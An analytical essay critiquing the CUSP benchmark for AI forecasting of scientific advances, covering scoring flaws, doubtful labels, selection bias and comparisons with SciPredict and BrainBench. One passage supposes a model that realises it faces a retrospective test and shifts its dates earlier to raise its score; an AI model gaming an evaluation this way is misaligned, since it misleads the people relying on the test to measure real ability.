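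Wu and colleagues similarly take the gap between match and feasibility to mean that the models can construct workable solutions but can't anticipate which ones researchers will carry out. In their supplement, they go further and describe detailed proposals that miss the paper's approach as "a signature of plausible-sounding hallucination". That is too harsh, because a method can differ from the paper's without being false. But the proposals haven't been shown to be workable either, since GPT-5.4-mini judged their feasibility by reading them and nobody carried them out.

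The options alone can't explain the gap between choosing and proposing either, because proposal questions also leave out the result. A fairer comparison would remove only the options from each method-choice question. Chandak and colleagues did this with competition mathematics and had a second model compare each answer with the correct one. Even a very small model did this almost perfectly, whereas under multiple choice the tested models often got credit for problems they could not solve without the options. Mathematics problems have a single right answer, however, so for CUSP the approach would work only on questions where the stated result leaves one plausible method.

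## Predicting whether an advance will happen

The six models correctly answered between 45.3% (LLaMA 3.3) and 52.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B) of the yes/no questions about events after their cutoffs. GPT-5.4, the best model at picking methods, got 49.1%. It did hardly any better (50.3%) on events before its cutoff, some of which were probably covered in its training data.

Always answering "no" scores 57.0%, higher than all the models, because 3,656 of the 6,411 yes/no questions are altered claims.

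Wu and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably judge whether an advance will be achieved. That may well be true, but the yes/no scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a forecaster with sensible views could get a similar score and some of the marked answers are doubtful.

### Models that mostly say yes and models that mostly say no

Most of the models lean heavily towards one answer. The table covers all events, before and after the cutoffs.

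| Model | Original claims accepted | Altered claims rejected | Reported score | Average of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 93.2% | 9.2% | 45.3% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5% | 39.7% | 49.9% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.7% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6% | 70.0% | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 76.6% | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.6% | 77.6% | 51.8% | 47.6% |
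| Always "yes" | 100% | 0% | 43.0% | 50.0% |
| Always "no" | 0% | 100% | 57.0% | 50.0% |

LLaMA 3.3's high accuracy on original claims is misleading because it also answered yes to 90.8% of the altered ones. GPT-OSS-20B tended to answer no, rejecting more than three quarters of the altered claims and an even larger share of the original ones.

A model that could distinguish original claims from altered ones would answer yes more often to the originals. GPT-5.4 did so 3.2 percentage points more often, and LLaMA 3.3 did so 2.4 points more often. The other four models answered yes more often to the altered claims, with the largest gap, 4.8 points, for GPT-OSS-20B. With this many questions, a gap of 4.8 points is unlikely to be due to chance. It may arise because many events have an altered claim but no original one, so the two sets cover somewhat different events. An added detail may also make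 a claim sound more like a real result.

LLaMA 3.3 and GPT-OSS-20B have cutoffs only six months apart, but LLaMA accepted 93% of the original claims and GPT-OSS accepted 18%. At least one model's estimate of how often specific advances arrive by a given month must be far off. This conclusion doesn't depend on the altered claims.

The models may answer "no" so often partly because they expect advances too late. Every yes/no question has a deadline, so a model that expects the result a year after the deadline has to answer "no". GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20B, which predict the latest dates on average, also accept the fewest original claims. LLaMA 3.3 has the smallest average delay and accepts the most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit this pattern, because it accepts few original claims even though it predicts earlier dates than most of the other models.

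### Two ways of combining the scores

The reported scores don't correct for these habits, because they count every question equally and are not the average of the two accuracies that Wu and colleagues describe. The supplement is inconsistent about this: one table prints the formula for the average, while another calls the yes/no results "pooled". The numbers match pooling, as GPT-5.4's score shows:

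(0.635 × 2,755 + 0.397 × 3,656) / 6,411 = 0.499

Under averaging, a model that always answers yes or always answers no scores 50%. Pooling favors models that often answer no, so the three that do so most often have the three highest reported scores. Under averaging, the two models that answer yes most often have the two highest scores.

The supplement lists the averages as "balanced accuracy", but the main results use the pooled figures. The models score near chance under either method, and the correlation between a model's answers and the marked answers ranges from −0.06 to 0.04.

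Pooling also distorts comparisons between fields, because about 64% of the yes/no questions on AI are altered claims, for which the correct answer is "no", compared with 46% of those on physics. LLaMA 3.3 scored 37.7% in AI and 53.8% in physics, but this gap need not reflect a difference in ability, since a model that always answered "yes" would score 35.8% and 53.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 60.2% in AI is the highest score by any model in any field, but always answering "no" would score 64.2% there.

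Wu and colleagues also list results for narrower subjects. Average accuracy ranges from 29% for the quantum Hall effect to 72% for Alzheimer's disease, but each figure comes from only 10 to 15 questions. They picked the highest- and lowest-scoring subjects in each field from a much longer list, so some extreme scores would have appeared by luck alone.

### What "no" means for an altered claim

The original claims have sound answers, because each result appears in a published abstract. The answers to altered claims are less certain.

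The question about thin films that block electromagnetic interference shows why. In *Electromagnetic interference shielding using metal and MXene thin films*, Kang, Kwon and colleagues (2025) put a layer of MXene, a family of very thin titanium compounds, between two layers of metal. Each 10 decibels of shielding cuts the power that gets through by a factor of ten, so their film, at 70 decibels, lets through one ten-millionth of it. A film with the 75 decibels in the altered claim would let through less than a third as much.

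The question is whether any method will reach 75 decibels by October 2025, but the abstract shows only what one team achieved. To establish that the answer is "no", someone would have to look for better films from other laboratories. Grok-3 used only the abstract, and Wu and colleagues describe no further search, yet they call the altered figures "unreached levels".

In this case "no" is probably right, because Kang and colleagues call their film's performance at 1 micrometre "unprecedented", and a rival would have had to beat that new record by 5 decibels within weeks. This reasoning doesn't apply to results that weren't records.

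The altered claim about shielding also drops a practical requirement in the original, that the film work with USB 3.0 flash drives and flexible Schottky diodes, a type of electronic component. A forecaster could therefore reasonably think the altered claim almost as likely as the original, even though it specifies more shielding.

Another problem is that GPT-4o's instructions for altering numerical claims suggest fairly small increases, such as from 94.2% to 95.8% or from 51.7% to 54.5%. Scores on AI tests often rise by that much within months, so another group may have reached the higher figure before the deadline.

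For claims without numbers, the instructions require an added condition. One suggested condition is that the method must use 50% fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which makes the task harder. Another is that the method "requires 3x the memory", a drawback that a reader could easily take as permission to use more memory, which would make the result easier to achieve. The marked answer is "no" in both cases.

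### Why a good forecaster could score 50%

A knowledgeable forecaster could score near 50% even if every marked answer were right. Suppose that in early 2025 an expert on shielding gives the original claim a probability of 0.30 and the altered claim 0.27. These numbers are invented, but a small gap is plausible because a new technique good enough for 70 decibels might well reach 75. Both probabilities are below 0.5, so the expert answers "no" to both claims. That answer is wrong for the original claim and right for the altered one, so the expert scores 50%.

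An optimist who gave the claims 0.70 and 0.63 would answer "yes" twice and also score 50%. Only a forecaster whose probabilities fall on either side of 0.5 can get both questions right. Suppose this happens with 10 pairs of claims out of 100, and that the forecaster gives the original claim the higher probability every time. The score is then

(10 × 2 + 90 × 1) / 200 = 55%

although the forecaster put the two claims in the right order in all 100 pairs.

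The expert may have been right to give 0.30 to something that happened, because a probability of 0.30 means that about 30 out of 100 such claims should come true. CUSP takes its original claims from published successes, so it would include some of those 30 and none of the 70 that failed. An expert who was exactly right about the hundred would be marked wrong on every claim included.

The same expert would also look overconfident. Answering "no" at probabilities of 0.30 and 0.27 means being 71.5% sure on average (70% and 73%), but only half the answers would be right, so confidence would exceed accuracy by 21.5 percentage points. After their cutoffs, the six models had gaps of between 9 points (DeepSeek R1) and 31 points (LLaMA 3.3), with GPT-5.4 at 19. The way CUSP selects and pairs its claims could produce gaps of this size, so the gaps alone don't show that the models' probabilities are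 bad.

DeepSeek R1's gap may be small because the model reported the probability of "yes" instead of its confidence in its answer. When it answered "no" to the altered claim about the language model GLM-4.5, it stated a confidence of 35%. A confidence of 35% in "no" would make "yes" the more likely answer, so the figure was probably the probability of "yes".

Brier scores from the sample of 500 events support this reading. On events after R1's cutoff, R1 scored 0.146 for original claims and 0.442 for altered ones, although it gets about half of each kind right. If R1 was reporting confidence in its own answers, it would have to be much more confident when right than when wrong on original claims, and much more confident when wrong than when right on altered ones. A model reporting the probability of "yes" would produce this pattern. If R1 was reporting that probability, its calibration results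 on yes/no questions are wrong, and the other models' answers need the same check.

A more informative measure would be how often a model gives the original claim a higher probability than the altered one. A model that can't tell the two apart would do this about half the time, and the shielding expert would pass. This measure needs no new answers from the models, because Wu and colleagues already collected a confidence with each answer. A "no" at 70% confidence becomes a probability of 0.30 that the claim is true. At least 1,645 events have both kinds of claim, so there are plenty of pairs to compare.

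A high score on this measure would still be only modest evidence of foresight, because a model can identify 75 decibels as harder to reach than 70 without predicting whether either will be reached. A low score would be more informative, since it would mean that the model can't even identify the harder target. A real test of foresight would also need claims that someone has checked and found false, such as public research goals that nobody met by their deadline. The models could then give a probability for each claim, instead of a yes or no, and receive a Brier score.

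### When the answer was already online

Wu and colleagues also tested models on the sample of 500 events using web search with no date limit. The source papers were online by then, so this tested whether the models could look up the answers. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the yes/no questions rose only from 49.9% to 59.9%. If the sample has the same mix of claims as the full set, 59.9% is three points better than always answering "no". GPT-4o reached 77.9% with the same kind of search, so a model could find many of the answers marked as correct.

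GPT-5.4 easily found the papers. On events after its cutoff, open search raised its accuracy on original claims by 34 percentage points but lowered its accuracy on altered claims by 16 points, because it answered yes to more of those too.

Wu and colleagues think the model errs because it finds the right paper but overlooks the detail that changes the answer. Their example is a study of metal catalysts, which often consist of tiny metal particles on an oxide surface. It found that for one group of metals, the attraction between metal atoms is the main factor in how the oxide affects the catalyst. The altered claim adds the condition "for particle sizes below 2 nm". GPT-5.4 found the paper, cited its general conclusion and answered yes without mentioning particle size.

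That was careless, but the answer may still be right. CUSP marks the claim as false because the abstract gives no figure of 2 nanometres. However, the abstract describes the theory as covering both metal nanoparticles and single metal atoms on oxides, and a single atom is far smaller than 2 nanometres. A chemist could reasonably say the study supports the altered claim.

The other printed example of an error has an even more doubtful label. The question is whether any publicly reported AI system will score at least 90% on Aider Polyglot, a programming test, by June 2025. CUSP's answer is no. GPT-5.4 answered yes, arguing that the top score was already about 85% and rising fast. Wu and colleagues fairly object that the model made a forecast when it should have looked for a result.

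On 1 April 2025, Bystrakova (2025) reported in *Refact.ai Agent scores highest on Aider's Polyglot Benchmark* that Refact.ai's coding agent scored 93.3%, or 92.9% without extra reasoning. The same agent had scored 76.4% two weeks earlier, so a raised threshold can be passed quickly.

By the CUSP question's wording, the answer should be "yes", even though Refact.ai's agent didn't follow the usual rules. The question requires only a publicly reported AI system and sets no limit on attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model normally gets two attempts at each of the 225 problems and sees the test results after a failed first attempt. Refact.ai's agent could take up to 30 steps per problem and run the tests repeatedly.

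Two examples can't show how many labels are wrong, though it is striking that Wu and colleagues chose both of them to illustrate mistakes by the model. A rough calculation gives some sense of scale. For wrong labels to explain all of GPT-5.4's misses with open search, about 70% of the altered claims would have to be true:

0.401 × 6,411 / 3,656 = 0.70

That is not believable, given how many of the claims go beyond new records. If 20% of the altered claims were true, a model that judged every claim correctly would still score 89%, and the wrong labels would account for a little over a quarter of GPT-5.4's misses. Most of the misses are therefore probably real errors, as Wu and colleagues argue. Specialists could settle the question by checking a sample of the altered claims that GPT-5.4 accepted.

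However, their explanation makes the main result harder to interpret. If GPT-5.4 overlooks a condition even when it has found the relevant paper, it may also overlook that condition when forecasting. A wrong answer to an altered claim could then come from careless reading, and the yes/no score would partly measure how closely a model reads the question.

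## Predicting when an advance will appear

LLaMA 3.3, the weakest of the six models at choosing methods, was the best at predicting dates. The table covers events before and after the cutoffs, and every mean and median error in it shows predicted dates later than the actual ones.

| Model | Mean error | Median error | Within 3 months | Within 6 | Within 12 | Within 24 | Average confidence | Date score |
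|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 4.9 months late | 4 months late | 25.2% | 45.7% | 74.6% | 93.7% | 74% | 0.500 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.5 | 15 | 14.8% | 25.6% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 57% | 0.300 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17.9 | 13 | 13.3% | 25.9% | 48.2% | 78.6% | 68% | 0.288 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.4 | 14 | 12.2% | 20.7% | 32.8% | 48.8% | 60% | 0.241 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 | 17 | 11.2% | 18.3% | 30.7% | 55.9% | 53% | 0.239 |
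| GPT-4o | 35.9 | 26 | 6.8% | 13.2% | 25.5% | 46.8% | 77% | 0.178 |

GPT-5.4 scored 0.241 on a scale where an exact date scores 1 and a date a year off scores 0.30. It would have got the same score by missing every date by 14 months. No model named the exact month more than 4% of the time.

GPT-5.4's average delay makes it look more accurate than it was, because early and late answers partly cancel out. On the sample of 500 events that Wu and colleagues used for their search tests, GPT-5.4 without search missed by an average of 38.8 months in either direction. That is more than twice its average delay, so many of its dates must have been far too early. It may have treated some of the results as already achieved by older work. GPT-4o missed by an average of 34.5 months on the same sample, close to its average delay, so nearly all of its misses were late.

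### Why LLaMA 3.3 comes first

Wu and colleagues found that several models tend to favour certain dates. The tendency is clearest in LLaMA 3.3, whose answers cluster around the middle of 2025. CUSP's events run from January 2024 to March 2026, so a date in mid-2025 is never more than about a year and a half from the right answer and is usually much closer.

To see how far this habit alone could take a model, imagine a program that answers "July 2025" to every question. July 2025 is LLaMA's average answer. If the events fall evenly across the 27 months, the program does about as well as LLaMA:

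| | Always "July 2025" | LLaMA 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 5.0 months late | 4.9 months late |
| Within 3 months | 26% | 25% |
| Within 6 months | 48% | 46% |
| Within 12 months | 78% | 75% |
| Within 24 months | 100% | 94% |
| Date score | 0.52 | 0.50 |

LLaMA may know something about when particular results were likely to appear, but its score gives no sign of it.

LLaMA also benefits from its early cutoff. Its average predicted date is 19 months after its training data ends, compared with 17 months for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12 for GPT-5.4. But those two models have later cutoffs, so their average predictions fall in June and August 2026, after the last of CUSP's events.

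Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster can also top a ranking through a single lucky guess. Suppose forecasters were asked before the 2024 election about American politics in 2025. One who assumed a winner and answered every question on that basis would do badly half the time, but would be more likely to come first than one who allowed for either party winning. LLaMA probably wasn't gambling, but its score similarly depends on one repeated guess.

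Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several periods with different starting dates. On events from the 12 months after the last event in CUSP, the July 2025 program would score only about 0.25. If LLaMA kept giving the same dates, its lead would probably disappear.

### Simple rules that beat the models

Wu and colleagues compare each model with a baseline that always predicts the average date of the events after that model's cutoff. The baseline scores between 0.578 and 0.857, depending on the cutoff, and beats every model. The gap is widest for GPT-5.4, which scores 0.270 on events after its cutoff, compared with the baseline's 0.857.

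This comparison is unfair to the models, because nobody could have known the average date in advance. The later events for GPT-5.4 all fall between September 2025 and March 2026, so someone who knew that range could pick any month in it and be at most six months off. Even the worst choice, the first or last month, would score about 0.76 if the events were evenly spread. The baseline's high score comes mostly from knowing when the test ends.

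A fairer rule would use only the model's cutoff. The last column below shows the score for always answering "one year after the cutoff", again assuming events are evenly spread.

| Model | Score, events before the cutoff | Score, events after the cutoff | Always one year after the cutoff, same later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.231 | 0.270 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.201 | 0.270 | 0.65 |
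| DeepSeek R1 | 0.145 | 0.328 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.126 | 0.336 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | no such events | 0.500 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | no such events | 0.178 | 0.53 |

This rule also beats all six models, although it uses no information about science or about when the test ends. But its success depends on the choice of one year. Always answering "two years after the cutoff" would score about 0.14 on GPT-5.4's later events, worse than GPT-5.4 did.

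GPT-5.4's average answer can serve as a baseline, which avoids having to choose a number. For events after its cutoff, that average was about September 2026. Giving that date every time would have scored about 0.4 instead of 0.27, so varying the date between events lowered its score.

GPT-5.4 might still put events in roughly the right order. The correlation between predicted and actual dates would test this, because predicting every date late by the same amount wouldn't lower it.

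### AI results and other fields

The models predicted dates much better for AI than for the natural sciences. In the supplement's table, the average date score across the six models is 0.46 for AI, 0.22 for physics, 0.21 for materials science and 0.19 for chemistry. The main text of the second version gives 0.48 for AI. A model that missed every date by about 8 months would get the AI score, and one that missed every date by 15 to 17 months would score about the same as the models did in the other three fields.

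Wu and colleagues conclude that the timing of progress is more predictable in AI than in other fields. That is possible, since AI papers follow one another quickly and often report progress on the same benchmarks. But the models may simply predict that everything in AI will happen soon, which would raise their scores because all the events in the test did happen soon. GPT-5.4 scored 0.473 in AI and 0.117 in chemistry, while LLaMA 3.3, which tends to answer mid-2025, scored 0.554 and 0.447. No other model reached 0.52 in AI, roughly the score a program that always answers July 2025 would get if AI events are evenly spread.

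Average scores vary even more between narrower subjects, from 0.06 in chemical engineering to 0.63 for policy gradient methods, a family of techniques for training AI by trial and error. Each of these figures is based on only 10 to 13 questions, so they are weak evidence of which subjects are easier to forecast.

### Why even perfect forecasts would look late

CUSP includes only events that had happened by March 2026. It leaves out advances that researchers were working towards in 2025 but had not achieved by the March cutoff, for which a late predicted date would have been right. Because of this omission, even a perfect forecaster would seem to predict advances too late.

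An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that in August 2025, at GPT-5.4's cutoff, there are 100 possible advances, with an average wait of 24 months. Suppose too that the waiting times are exponential, which means that an advance that hasn't happened yet is always equally likely to happen in the coming month. Half of the advances will then arrive within

24 × ln 2 = 16.6 months

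A forecaster who knows all this but can't tell the 100 advances apart might answer "16.6 months" for each one. As a median, this answer is perfectly calibrated, because half of the advances come earlier and half come later.

CUSP would include only the advances that arrived within seven months. Their share is

1 − e^(−7/24) = 0.25

so about 25 of the 100 would enter the test. The average wait for those 25 is

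24 − 7 × e^(−7/24) / (1 − e^(−7/24)) = 3.3 months

The forecasts would look 13.3 months late on average (16.6 − 3.3), and they would be late for every one of the 25 events.

GPT-5.4's average delay on events after its cutoff was 9.5 months, less than in this example. The same calculation gives a delay of about nine months if the average wait is 18 months instead of 24. Nobody knows the true average wait for the kind of advances CUSP describes, so the 9.5-month delay can't show whether GPT-5.4 is too pessimistic.

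The effect is weaker for models with earlier cutoffs, because more of the slow advances have had time to arrive. With a 27-month window and an average wait of 24 months, the calibrated forecaster would look 5.6 months late, which is close to LLaMA 3.3's 4.9 months. The average wait would have to be nearly six years for the same effect to explain GPT-4o's 35.9 months.

LLaMA's median error was 4 months and GPT-4o's was 26, even though their cutoffs are only two months apart and they answered questions about the same events. Selection affects both models almost equally, so it can't explain this difference.

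### Wider problems with retrospective tests

The selection effect is one form of a general problem with retrospective tests, where the question writers already know the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will discover alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because if nobody had discovered it by 2035, the traveller could not yet know the answer.

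The same reasoning would work on CUSP. A model that realised it was taking a retrospective test could infer that every event had already happened and predict earlier dates, which would raise its score without improving its ability to forecast. Paleka and colleagues mostly worry that such flaws make models look too good, but on date questions, a model that takes the question at face value will look worse at forecasting than it is.

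Their remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer can already be checked. CUSP's date questions can't meet this condition, because the right answer for an unfinished project might be 2030. Using public research goals with deadlines would avoid this problem for both date and yes/no questions, because unmet goals would stay in the test. Medical studies of survival similarly include patients who are still alive when the study ends.

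Questions written after the event can also be too specific. Paleka and colleagues examined a set of forecasting questions that other researchers had generated from news reports. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. By their own subjective estimate, more than 90% of the questions in that set had this problem.

CUSP's question about shielding films, which specifies exact decibels and thicknesses, has a similar problem. Before the paper appeared, someone might have asked when thin films would block interference better, but hardly anyone would have asked about those figures. A sensible forecaster might think that no one would ever report exactly that combination, but the date question doesn't allow that answer.

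Knowledge cutoffs are another weak point. Developers publish them to show when a model's information may be out of date, and don't guarantee that the model has no later information. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year. It responded that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November. They note that this may have been a good guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a possible visit.

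They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or counting only events after the model's release. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, the last month that CUSP covers, so the stricter rule would leave it with almost nothing to forecast. However, leaked information should make a model's predicted dates more accurate, and GPT-5.4's were poor for events both before and after its cutoff. For date questions, the selection of events is probably a bigger problem than leakage.

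### Errors that selection doesn't explain

The way events were selected can't explain why a model gives the same few dates for unrelated events, so this clustering is a real weakness. It also helps to explain the odd result that all four models with events on both sides of their cutoffs got better date scores on the later ones. Those events are closer to the dates these models give most often.

The late dates for events before the cutoff are also real errors, since those results were already public. But the wording of the questions partly explains them. Wu and colleagues print one question in which the model must predict "by which date in the future" an AI system will score 21.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge in many subjects. The answer is June 2025, two months before GPT-5.4's cutoff. If GPT-5.4 had learned this date in training, it would have to ignore the words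 "in the future" to answer correctly.

That wording can't account for all of the error. The earliest answer it allows is the month after the cutoff. If DeepSeek R1 had given that month for every event before its cutoff, it would have scored about 0.68, again assuming an even spread, but it scored 0.145. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.4 are 0.41 and 0.231. These models usually failed to recognise that a result was already out or soon would be. This is mainly a failure to recall or use what was in the training data, so it is weak evidence of how well they forecast.

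The evidence on confidence is harder to interpret, because it isn't clear what it means for a model to be 60% sure of a month. Wu and colleagues compare confidence with the date score in one table and with the share of answers within 12 months of the correct date in another. LLaMA 3.3 looks overconfident by 24 percentage points in the first comparison and almost perfectly calibrated in the second.

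On events after its cutoff, GPT-5.4's confidence was 23 points higher than the share of its answers that fell within 12 months of the correct date. Selection alone could produce a gap of that size. In the example with 100 advances, the calibrated forecaster would be 52% sure of being within a year of the right date. Its forecasts would be that close for only about 8 of the 25 advances in the test, or 31%, so it would look overconfident by 21 points.

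This explanation doesn't work for events before the cutoff, where the gap was 28 points for GPT-5.4 and 53 for both DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-20B. It also doesn't work for GPT-4o, which was tested on the full 27 months of events. Over that window, the calibrated forecaster would be right 74% of the time and would look underconfident. GPT-4o's average confidence was 77%, but only 25.5% of its predicted dates were within a year of the correct one, and fewer than half were within two years.

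## People and models predicting the same results

The models' low scores on CUSP could mean that they forecast badly, or that nobody could do better with the same information. To find out, Wu and colleagues asked people and GPT-4o about the same 100 AI events. Both had the same evidence from a restricted search (a web search limited to pages from before the knowledge cutoff). People got 73.0% of the yes/no questions and 67.0% of the method-choice questions right, compared with 52.5% and 40.0% for GPT-4o. People scored 0.65 on dates, which is what a forecaster would get by missing every date by 4.3 months. GPT-4o scored 0.54, equivalent to missing every date by 6.2 months.

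Wu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the questions alone can't explain the models' failures. But in other studies, models have matched experts at predicting research results or beaten them by a wide margin.

### What people may have known

A lead of 27 percentage points on 100 method-choice questions is unlikely to be luck. But Wu and colleagues don't state how many people took part, so the scores could come from a few unusually good forecasters.

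They also chose the model with the oldest knowledge cutoff of the six, October 2023. GPT-5.4 got 82% of CUSP's method-choice questions on AI right without any evidence, well above people's 67% here. Most of those questions were about events before GPT-5.4's cutoff, but across all fields it did only about four points worse on later events. People would therefore probably not have beaten GPT-5.4 at choosing methods, but they might have on yes/no questions, since none of the six models got more than 60.2% of those right in AI.

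A bigger problem is hindsight, because the participants answered after many of the events had happened. They were told to skip any question whose paper, benchmark result or event they thought they recognised. That excludes memories of a particular result, but not general knowledge of the period. Someone who followed AI in 2025 could answer a question like the one about GLM-4.5's scores by knowing how good models had become, without having heard of GLM-4.5. GPT-4o had to forecast from knowledge that ended in 2023. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out some familiarity with published work among the participants.

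Hindsight also helps people predict dates. Anyone who realised that the questions came from published papers would not have answered 2028, which was GPT-4o's average prediction across CUSP. The yes/no and method-choice questions contain the month that the date question asks for, so a person who saw them first could have copied it, although the score of 0.65 suggests that few people did.

The yes/no result is the most interesting, because even a sensible forecaster could score close to 50% on these questions. GPT-4o's score of 52.5% is impossible with 100 answers but equals 105 out of 200, so each event probably came with both an original and an altered claim. If so, giving the same answer every time would score 50%, and people did far better. Either the questions are easier to answer than the models' scores suggest, or people had help that GPT-4o lacked. Seeing both claims together could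 have been part of that help, since people could then guess that the more demanding one was false. Wu and colleagues don't say whether the claims were shown together.

Wu and colleagues limited the study to AI so that the participants would have comparable expertise. Across all of CUSP, GPT-4o was worse at choosing methods in AI (46%) than in biology (57%), so the people's lead might be smaller in other fields.

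### Predicting what an experiment will show

In Scale AI's SciPredict test, forecasters predict the outcomes of real experiments. They don't have to judge whether anyone will attempt the work or when it will be finished. The test has 405 questions from papers published after March 2025, half in biology and a quarter each in physics and chemistry. Earlier tests of this kind mostly covered the behavioural and social sciences, where measurements are often less precise.

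Specialists wrote the questions by hand. The whole process took 7,380 hours and cost $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 per question. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice and 32% ask for a description of the outcome. The other 28% ask for a number, which counts as right if it falls within a range experts consider acceptable.

A separate group of experts, three quarters of whom had doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields and got about 20% right. The 15 models got between 14% and 26%. On Scale AI's leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro comes first with 25.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 23.1%. A score of around 20% on 405 questions has a margin of error of about four points, so the best model is at most slightly ahead of the experts. Guessing at random on the multiple-choice questions alone would give roughly 10% to 13% overall, so neither is far above chance. The newest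 models on the leaderboard date from December 2025, so these scores are about a year out of date.

Two of the models evaluated in CUSP also took this test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22.6% and LLaMA 3.3 scored 18.2%. The gap was about 4 points, compared with 26 points on CUSP's method-choice questions, so whatever makes Claude better at choosing methods seems to help much less with predicting outcomes.

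Scale AI also found that models did better on SciPredict's multiple-choice questions than on the same questions without options. This supports the suspicion that CUSP's options contribute to models' high scores on choosing methods, although SciPredict's options come from specialists and describe outcomes instead of methods.

When specialists supplied relevant background from earlier research, the models' accuracy rose by about 3 points on average. Part of this gain came from facts the models had already learned, since accuracy usually fell when Scale AI left those facts out. But when the models wrote their own background notes before answering, most of them did worse than with no notes. Apparently, they had learned useful facts but could not pick out the relevant ones.

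### Telling real results from altered ones

The models outperformed people much more clearly in neuroscience. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested both groups on BrainBench, a set of 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Specialists wrote a second version of each abstract with the same background and methods but a different result. They might change "decreases" to "increases" or swap the roles of two brain regions. Both groups had to pick the real abstract.

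The 171 neuroscientists whose answers counted averaged 63.4% correct, and the 15 models averaged 81.4%. Human accuracy rose only to 66.2% when Luo and colleagues limited the answers to those from people whose self-rated expertise on the abstract was in the top fifth.

The models did not answer in words. Luo and colleagues measured each abstract's perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a model:

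perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A token is a word or part of a word. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. The abstract with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

These models were small and early by today's standards. Some had only 7 billion parameters, and they did about as well as larger ones. The scores are therefore outdated as a measure of what AI can do, but they are still the strongest result in favour of models over experts.

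Memorisation probably doesn't explain why the models beat the experts. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, and a standard check for memorised text found none. Luo and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts, and it still beat the experts.

It is less clear whether BrainBench tests forecasting. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) calls the task easy, noting that even a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scores over 80%. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also do very well. This suggests that models can succeed by picking up statistical patterns that may have little in common with how a scientist would reason about an experiment, though it doesn't show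 that they cheat.

One source of such patterns is the abstract itself. Researchers write the opening sentences after they know the result, and they tend to introduce a study in a way that leads up to its findings. A scientist planning the experiment would have no such text to read. Luo and colleagues found that the models performed much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so the models weren't just detecting awkward edits. But this control can't separate knowledge of neuroscience from hints in the introduction.

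The altered abstracts resemble CUSP's altered claims, but Luo and colleagues were more careful about one source of wrong labels. When they had GPT-4 write 100 extra cases, they warned it that some changes, such as activity in another brain region, might be true of the study even though the abstract didn't mention them. CUSP's instructions for altering claims don't include this warning.

### Choosing between research ideas

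Wen and colleagues removed the results from the text. Their forecasters read descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety rules, and predicted which would do better on most benchmarks in a set. Each pair came from a comparison within a single paper, which avoids differences in how separate teams run tests.

To compare their AI system with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics in language AI, who spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), while the AI system was right on 29 (64.4%). The system combined a search of older papers with a version of GPT-4.1 that Wen's team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs.

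The system's lead of seven pairs is suggestive but not conclusive. If only the best researcher on each topic had answered, chosen after the answers were known, the people would have got 27 pairs right, two fewer than the system. The system's score of 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs, which no group of people attempted, is better evidence of its ability.

Before this training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% on the full test, and Wen and colleagues report that other leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than random guessing. This may understate the models' ability, because each model answered every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and inconsistent answers counted as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, so a score of 50% could reflect some real ability. The human researchers answered each pair only once.

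Training a model on past comparisons could also teach it shortcuts, such as favouring longer or newer ideas. Wen and colleagues tested for many of these. In one test, they added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, and the system remained accurate. It slightly favoured longer, more complicated and more specialised ideas, but it still did better than chance when those ideas lost.

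The cleanest test of the system used unpublished ideas, so leakage was impossible. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours on each idea to find out whether it worked. The system got 21 of 33 comparisons right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least this well about 8% of the time, so the result needs to be confirmed on a larger sample.

More recent work also suggests that training and relevant experience help. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on comparisons of research ideas matched or beat leading models. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of real experiments to test predictions about changes to AI systems. Giving a model knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual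 outcomes by 0.27. Across 13 models, such knowledge could help more than switching models or letting the model reason for longer.

Wu and colleagues asked the models in CUSP for forecasts without training any of them to forecast. The same models might score much higher with that training.

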